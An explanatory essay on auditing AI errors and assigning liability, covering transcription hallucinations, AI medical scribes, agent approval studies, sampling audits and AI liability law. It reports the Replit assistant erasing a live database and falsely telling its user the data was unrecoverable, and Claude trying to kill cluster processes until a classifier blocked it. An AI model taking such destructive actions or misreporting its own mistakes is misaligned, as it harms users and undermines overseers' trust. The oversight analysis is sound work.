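When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained more harmful additions: violence or sexual innuendo; false names, relationships or illnesses; or phrases that belong in a broadcast, such as thanks for watching.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. People with aphasia pause more, and Whisper is more likely to invent text when a larger share of the recording contains no speech.

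The usual measure of transcription quality barely registers such errors. The word error rate counts the words a system substitutes (S), inserts (I) or deletes (D), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

If a patient speaks 1,000 words and the software invents a ten-word sentence about a drug allergy, the word error rate rises by one percentage point, as it would if the software misspelt ten filler words. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found rates of 6% to 9% for control speakers across six commercial services, so one extra point would hardly stand out. A reader can often guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence about an allergy looks like something the patient could have said.

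Whisper improved after the first tests. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. They had found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through five competitors' services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

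Later tests have found the problem in other speech models. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them produced text for 25% to 36% of files that contained noise but no speech. The researchers' own model did so for 4.5%, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem by training models to avoid it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper still produces sentences for silent audio, and that developers have trained other models on its transcripts, so its mistakes can spread to them.

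### Medical notes without the recording

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but companies built medical products on it. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using one from the company Nabla. It drafts a note of the patient's visit and then erases the audio, which Nabla said it did for data safety. By then it had transcribed about 7 million visits. (Schellmann is also one of the researchers behind *Careless Whisper*.)

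Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy but removes the only evidence that could settle what someone said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla replied that doctors had to edit and approve each note. According to techyes (2024), Nabla also said that a second model checked the facts in a note against the transcript and the patient's context, and that nobody had ever reported invented text as a significant issue.

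Neither answer is very reassuring. Checking a note against the transcript can miss a sentence that Whisper invented, because the transcript contains it too. A doctor can report an invented sentence only after noticing it, and without the audio, the doctor has to rely on memory of the conversation. With the patients' consent, a clinic could keep the recordings of a small random sample of visits until someone has compared them with the notes.

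The University of California, Davis used fewer resources to check an AI note-taker, or scribe, before adopting it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-month pilot in 2024, in which 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them. The doctors found invented content in 11.5% of the checked notes, omissions in 18%, and errors that could have seriously harmed the patient if nobody had corrected them in 5.3%, or 19 notes. One draft wrongly listed diabetes, and another included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin.

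If the 5.3% holds for all the notes, about 400 drafts contained a dangerous error. Doctors probably corrected many of these. But of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, they left 15% exactly as the software had written them. Some of those drafts will have needed no changes, and an edited note can still contain its most serious error, so the figure does not show how many mistakes reached patients' records. The doctors were also checking the notes against their own memory of the visits, typically four hours later.

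Ontario found errors in AI scribes and approved them anyway. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose its 20 approved vendors. Each had produced notes from the same two simulated conversations, and all 20 made mistakes.

| Mistake in at least one test | Vendors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about mental health | 17 |
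| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or treatment | 9 |

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation, with no minimum, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval. Will Falk, a health care consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests were several years old and that the systems had improved since. The systems may well have improved, but the province had not required vendors to prove it, and the arrangement with them began only in April 2025.

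The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, responded to the audit by saying that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026). Green objects to this kind of reassurance. Under their guidelines, Ontario's doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI notes are worse than human ones. In a test for the US Veterans Health Administration, 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI tools and 18 people on five standardised cases, and gave the AI notes lower scores (HealthDay, 2026). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, compared 18 pairs of notes and found that the AI notes scored higher, averaging 37 points out of 40 against 35 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes scored higher mostly because they were more thorough and better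 organised. They scored slightly lower on accuracy, but 18 pairs are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

### Approving an agent's actions

A doctor can correct a scribe's draft, but an agent may run a command that nobody can undo, so its developer can have the user approve each action first. Anthropic long made this the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, whose logs record how users responded.

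Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions went ahead.

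Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most actions are routine, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test whether people were reviewing requests carefully, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 14%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

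An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It let through only six that the testers caught, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most approvals with this classifier. The testers were also not risking their own work, and people with something to lose might do better. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The sign-off that Ontario's auditor recommends for medical notes could also become less careful with repetition.

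Logs show what an agent did more clearly than whether it should have done it. In February 2026 Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, using Claude to classify them. About 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The company also could not reliably link separate requests into one session, so it could not trace a harmful result back through a series of harmless-looking steps. It also could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test.

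Users may also struggle to see what a system has done. In July 2025, the Replit assistant described earlier erased a live database and told its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored. Lemkin found that it could. An agent's account of its own mistake therefore cannot replace a backup or a log that the agent does not write.

A deployer can learn about a system's errors from blocked actions before any harm occurs. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand units of the company's computing cluster and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips in the middle of training jobs, before a classifier stopped it. Records of blocked actions have their own selective labels, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, and a harmful action that the classifier allows looks like any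 other permitted one.

### Random samples and stop rules

A sampling audit fills that gap. The deployer picks cases at random, including those the system passed and nobody questioned, and has someone check them against independent evidence. The checkers should form their own view before they see the system's answer. At UC Davis, filling in the assessment form took a median of 38 seconds, so the forms for 300 notes would take a little over three hours, though reading the notes takes longer. By the 3/n rule, finding no serious errors in 300 notes would put the rate below 1%. Detecting rarer errors requires larger samples, or samples that include more of the riskiest cases.

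An audit does little good if nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. A stop rule settles this in advance. For example, a clinic that tolerates serious errors in 1% of its draft notes might check 100 random notes a week and suspend the software if it finds four or more such errors.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of stopping in a given week |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 74% |

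Under this rule, the clinic would stop needlessly about once a year. If the rate jumped to 5%, the clinic would have a 93% chance of stopping within two weeks, but if the rate only doubled, it would take seven weeks on average to stop. With a stricter rule, it would stop sooner but also have more needless stops. Toeslagen had no such rule, and suspended its model in 2019 only because it needed the officials elsewhere.

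If Claude Code can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's published test, people caught only 14% of dangerous commands. They may do better after several blocks, because such a request is unusual enough to attract attention, but the test did not cover that situation.

### Reporting serious incidents

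A deployer that finds a serious error may be the only one that knows about it, while hundreds of others use the same software. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a developer will have to report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. A deployer that discovers one will have to alert the developer and the authorities. Serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify, as could a fatal crash.

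The duty to report depends on someone connecting the harm to the system. This is usually easy after a crash, but a job applicant who never hears back has nothing to report, nor does an employer that has not checked its rejections.

Registers compiled from news stories have the opposite problem of including things that are not incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that lists the mammogram experiment as an incident in which AI harmed people's health (OECD's *AI-Induced Automation Bias Reduces Mammogram Diagnostic Accuracy* (2023)). The researchers had supplied the wrong suggestions on purpose, and the images were more than three years old.

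Even accurate reports give only a count of failures. To calculate a crash rate, for example, researchers also need the distance driven, which Waymo publishes but other driverless car companies do not.

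## Who answers for the harm

Finding an error does not determine who has to pay for the harm. In the seven cases, a few of the people harmed received money and many received nothing, though the table may omit private settlements.

| Case | Who paid | Who was punished | What the people harmed received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice matching | ETS, £1.6 million to the Home Office | Nobody for the false accusations | If a judge cleared them, normally six months' permission to stay |
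| Uber test car | Nobody by court order | The operator, whom a court convicted | No public award |
| Police face searches | Detroit, $300,000 | Nobody known | Robert Williams got the $300,000, Porcha Woodruff lost, others are still suing |
| Epic sepsis score | Nobody known | Nobody known | Nothing known |
| COMPAS | Nobody known | Nobody known | Eric Loomis lost his appeal |
| Dutch fraud scores | The state, including a €2.75 million fine on the finance minister | The cabinet resigned | Compensation for recognised victims |
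| Hiring software | Nobody so far | Nobody known | The Workday lawsuit is undecided |

ETS paid the government £1.6 million, about £48 for each invalid UK result, while some students spent more than £40,000 fighting the accusation. The Dutch fine moved public money from one part of the state to another.

In some of the cases where nobody paid, there was no clear victim, and it is hard to sue over a harm that nobody can trace to the software. Nobody has shown that the first Epic model made any particular patient's care worse, and Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

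### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

The Tempe operator fits this description only in part. A court convicted her, while Uber faced no charges despite its weak supervision, and nobody who designed her job had to answer in court. But she had real control, because she could have watched the road instead of streaming a show, so it was fair to blame her.

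The Dutch affair does not fit at all. The officials who stopped people's allowances were closest to the model, but the cabinet resigned and the minister was fined. One reason may be that thousands of parents had received the same treatment under the same strict rules, so nobody could plausibly blame one careless clerk.

In the police cases, Detroit paid for its detective's mistake, whereas the Kentucky ruling lets a man sue a detective personally. That detective is accused of seeking an arrest without checking the match. Checking was within his control, so he would not be a crumple zone either if he were found liable.

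### Contracts and secrecy

Developers can use contracts to leave the risk with their customers. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the drugstore chain Rite Aid bought face recognition from a vendor that promised nothing about accuracy in its contract and disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. The FTC took Rite Aid to court but not the vendor. Secrecy protects developers too. Northpointe never had to reveal the weights in COMPAS, and Workday has so far kept its bias tests confidential.

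ETS, which supplied the voice matching, is an exception because it paid. The money went to the Home Office, which had government lawyers, and not to the students. Uber and the Dutch benefits agency built their own systems, so they had no vendor to share the blame with.

A contract can settle whether a vendor or its customer bears a loss, but it can't remove the legal rights of a job applicant who never signed it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge let applicants sue the vendor directly, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. If other courts agree, disclaimers will protect vendors much less.

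### Disproving a score

People such as Loomis and the accused students often had to argue against something they could not examine.

Robert Williams and Angela Lipps could not examine the software either, but they didn't need to in order to dispute the match. A face match implied they had been in a particular place at a particular time, and Lipps's bank records showed she had been elsewhere. An innocent student accused of having used a stand-in two years earlier seldom has a record like that, and nobody can disprove a prediction about what they will do in future.

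Even Lipps spent more than five months in jail before the proof came. A right to challenge a decision is much more useful if people can exercise it before the decision takes effect.

### The Rite Aid order

The FTC's case against Rite Aid led to an unusual remedy, a ban on the company's use of face recognition. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. Staff built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, often from blurred camera stills or phone photos. The software alerted employees when it matched a customer to the list. For most entries, employees were meant to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

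In one five-day period, a single photo produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 Rite Aid stores between New York and Seattle. Another photo, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. These made up nearly 5% of all the company's alerts in that period, so the total must have been a little over 20,000.

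Rite Aid could have found these errors by counting the alerts for each photo, without identifying any customers, because nobody can visit 130 stores across a continent in five days.

In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or asked either of its two vendors whether anyone else had. Once the system was running, the company did not track how many alerts were wrong. Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

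To settle the case, Rite Aid accepted these terms:

- It could not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years.
- It had to delete the photos it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same.
- Before using any other automated system that identifies people by their bodies, it would need good evidence of accuracy. It would then have to monitor the system and shut it down if it could not control the risks.
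- It had to tell people when it added them to such a system or acted against them because of it, and answer their complaints in writing.

Rite Aid denied the allegations about face recognition. According to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023), the company said the allegations concerned a pilot that had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

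The ban did not depend on any one customer proving a loss, and the deletion requirement covered what the company had built from the photos. But the order came years after the surveillance had stopped, and the FTC announced no payments to the people accused. Rite Aid was already bankrupt by then. The Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025) reported that the company closed its last stores in October 2025, which was less than two years into the ban.

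### Three rules for an agent's mistake

A classifier's deployer usually decides what to do with a score, so the deployer is the natural party to blame for harm. An agent, however, may take a step that neither its developer nor its deployer chose. Lawyers can apply at least three existing rules, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ.

A photo storage company buys an agent from a developer and offers it under its own name. Anna, a customer, asks the agent to tidy her account. It deletes 4,000 family photos that it mistakes for duplicates and charges a €600 storage plan to her card. A specialist recovers the photos for €2,000.

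Under negligence, Anna has to show that the company or the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. One test of reasonable care, which comes from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose keeping deleted photos for 30 days would cost €1 per customer a year. If the agent wrongly deletes the photos of one customer in 500 each year, the expected loss per customer is €2,000/500, or €4, and the company should have kept them. If it happens to one customer in 5,000, the expected loss is €0.40, and Anna gets nothing for the same damage. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why untested systems are a problem for negligence law, since nobody can say which precautions were worth taking without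 knowing the error rate.

Under strict product liability, Anna has to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. But these laws cover only some kinds of damage. Under the new EU rules described below, she could recover the €2,000 but not the €600. If she were a wedding photographer and the photos were her work, she could recover neither amount.

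The third rule makes the deployer responsible for its agent, much as employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. The storage company would owe Anna €2,600 and could then try to recover it from the developer. A court would first have to decide what counts as a wrong by software, since a program cannot be careless. It might ask whether a clerk who did the same thing would have been careless.

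| Rule | What Anna has to show | Photos (€2,000) | Storage plan (€600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care | Only if a worthwhile precaution was missing | Uncertain, since many courts limit claims for money alone |
| Strict product liability (EU) | The agent was defective | Yes | No |
| Deployer's responsibility | The agent did wrong while working for the company | Yes | Yes, unless it was acting for Anna |

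The last cell may cause the most trouble. Anna gave the instruction, so the company could argue that the agent was hers and that she has to accept what it bought. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer.

Holding the storage company responsible as the deployer makes the most sense in this example, because it decided to let the agent delete files and spend money without asking. The company could have required Anna's approval for both, or kept a backup. The developer had no control over either choice. If the agent had instead ignored a working approval step, it would make more sense to hold the developer responsible.

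### The airline chatbot

A small Canadian case is often cited on this point, though the chatbot involved only gave information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the website, customers could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

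In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

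Rivers decided the case on negligence, although accounts of it sometimes say that it made companies automatically liable for their chatbots. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, and he did not look into what testing would have been reasonable, so the wrong answer was practically enough to establish negligence. This made the case easy for Moffatt, who had a screenshot and no lawyer. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, however, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better.

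### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, so Anna could claim from the storage company, and also from the developer if a defective component caused the harm. She could collect the full amount from either, and no contract can take away that right.

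The directive also helps people who cannot inspect the system. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

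A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence matters especially for systems that nobody fully understands, because a developer might invoke it for a strange failure deep inside a neural network. But it depends on what anybody could have discovered, so a developer can't use it to excuse skipping an available test. Nor can a company that still controls its software through updates use it for a defect that became discoverable while the company had that control.

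The list of harms is limited to death and injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property, and the loss of private data. If similar rules had applied to the seven cases, they would have covered the death in Tempe and any patient injured because of a defective sepsis score. A lost visa, a night in jail, a stopped allowance or a rejected job application would not have counted by itself.

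The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for proposing a new one. The new product liability rules need national laws to take effect. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill to parliament.

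### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the US in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the changes. The old law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to assess the risks and take care to prevent discrimination. Industry objected to the burden, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May 2026 the state replaced those duties with a duty to inform the people affected.

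From 1 January 2027, a company that uses software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or certain other essentials must tell people so. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person who does not simply defer to the software's output. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that people can correct wrong facts about themselves but not the score. An applicant rated a "low" match could therefore fix a wrong graduation date but not dispute the rating.

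Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, when someone sues for discrimination under existing law, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Neither party can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

Dividing damages by fault can leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault and the deployer 30%, but the developer is bankrupt. Unless another Colorado rule makes the deployer liable for the whole sum, the victim gets $30,000. Under the EU directive, the victim could collect the full amount from either company.

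The new law creates no new right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties to inform people. It exempts some fraud prevention and most uses by hospitals, and its list of important decisions does not include arrests or sentences. It fits hiring software best of the seven cases. It would not help Anna, because deleting her photos was not a decision about her access to a job or service.

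### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals for the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| | Who would test the models | What a developer would need |
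|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Anna might not count as a third party, because she was using the agent herself. If the agent had broken into another company's server to find more storage, that company would count as one. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and it has one Republican backer.

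Senators of both parties have also proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users when advanced models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that relies on liability for severe harm to enforce the other duties, but describes that liability as the hardest part to define because the framework states it only as a principle.

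### Does liability slow useful systems?

When Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 to let people sue over AI as a defective product, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that his plans would set back American AI and the economy. The objection has had political success. California's governor vetoed a bill that included liability for AI developers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills dropped liability and focused on transparency.

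Supporters of liability answer that people will adopt AI more readily if they know they can get compensation. The Council of the EU has made this argument for the new product rules. Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a blunter reply from a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Neither reply includes an estimate of how many useful products liability would delay.

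The objection is strongest when a system prevents harm to people who don't pay for it. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over some distance and have to pay for the 60 in which they were at fault. A driverless car that causes 80 over the same distance is safer, but it costs more to insure if its maker has to pay for all 80. A driverless car that causes only 20 is cheaper to insure even under this stricter rule. Lawmakers could remove the disadvantage and still hold carmakers liable by applying the same rule to drivers and carmakers.

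### Small harms to many people

Lawsuits also work badly when a system does a little harm to a lot of people. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly deprives each of 100,000 applicants of a one-in-1,000 chance of a job worth €30,000 to them. Together they lose 100 jobs, worth €3 million. Each applicant's expected loss is €30, too little to pay for a lawyer, and nobody can show that they would have been one of the 100.

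Combining many claims makes the case worth bringing. The EU directive lets someone sue on behalf of a group of injured people, and the age claim against Workday is also joint. But a large group still needs evidence, such as the bias tests that Workday has kept confidential.

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue, as the FTC did with Rite Aid and the data protection authority did in the Netherlands. They also choose which cases to pursue. Colorado's attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt to the new law, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise is too vague for businesses to rely on. It offers job applicants little reassurance either, because an employer that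 never checked its hiring tool may not have intended any violation.
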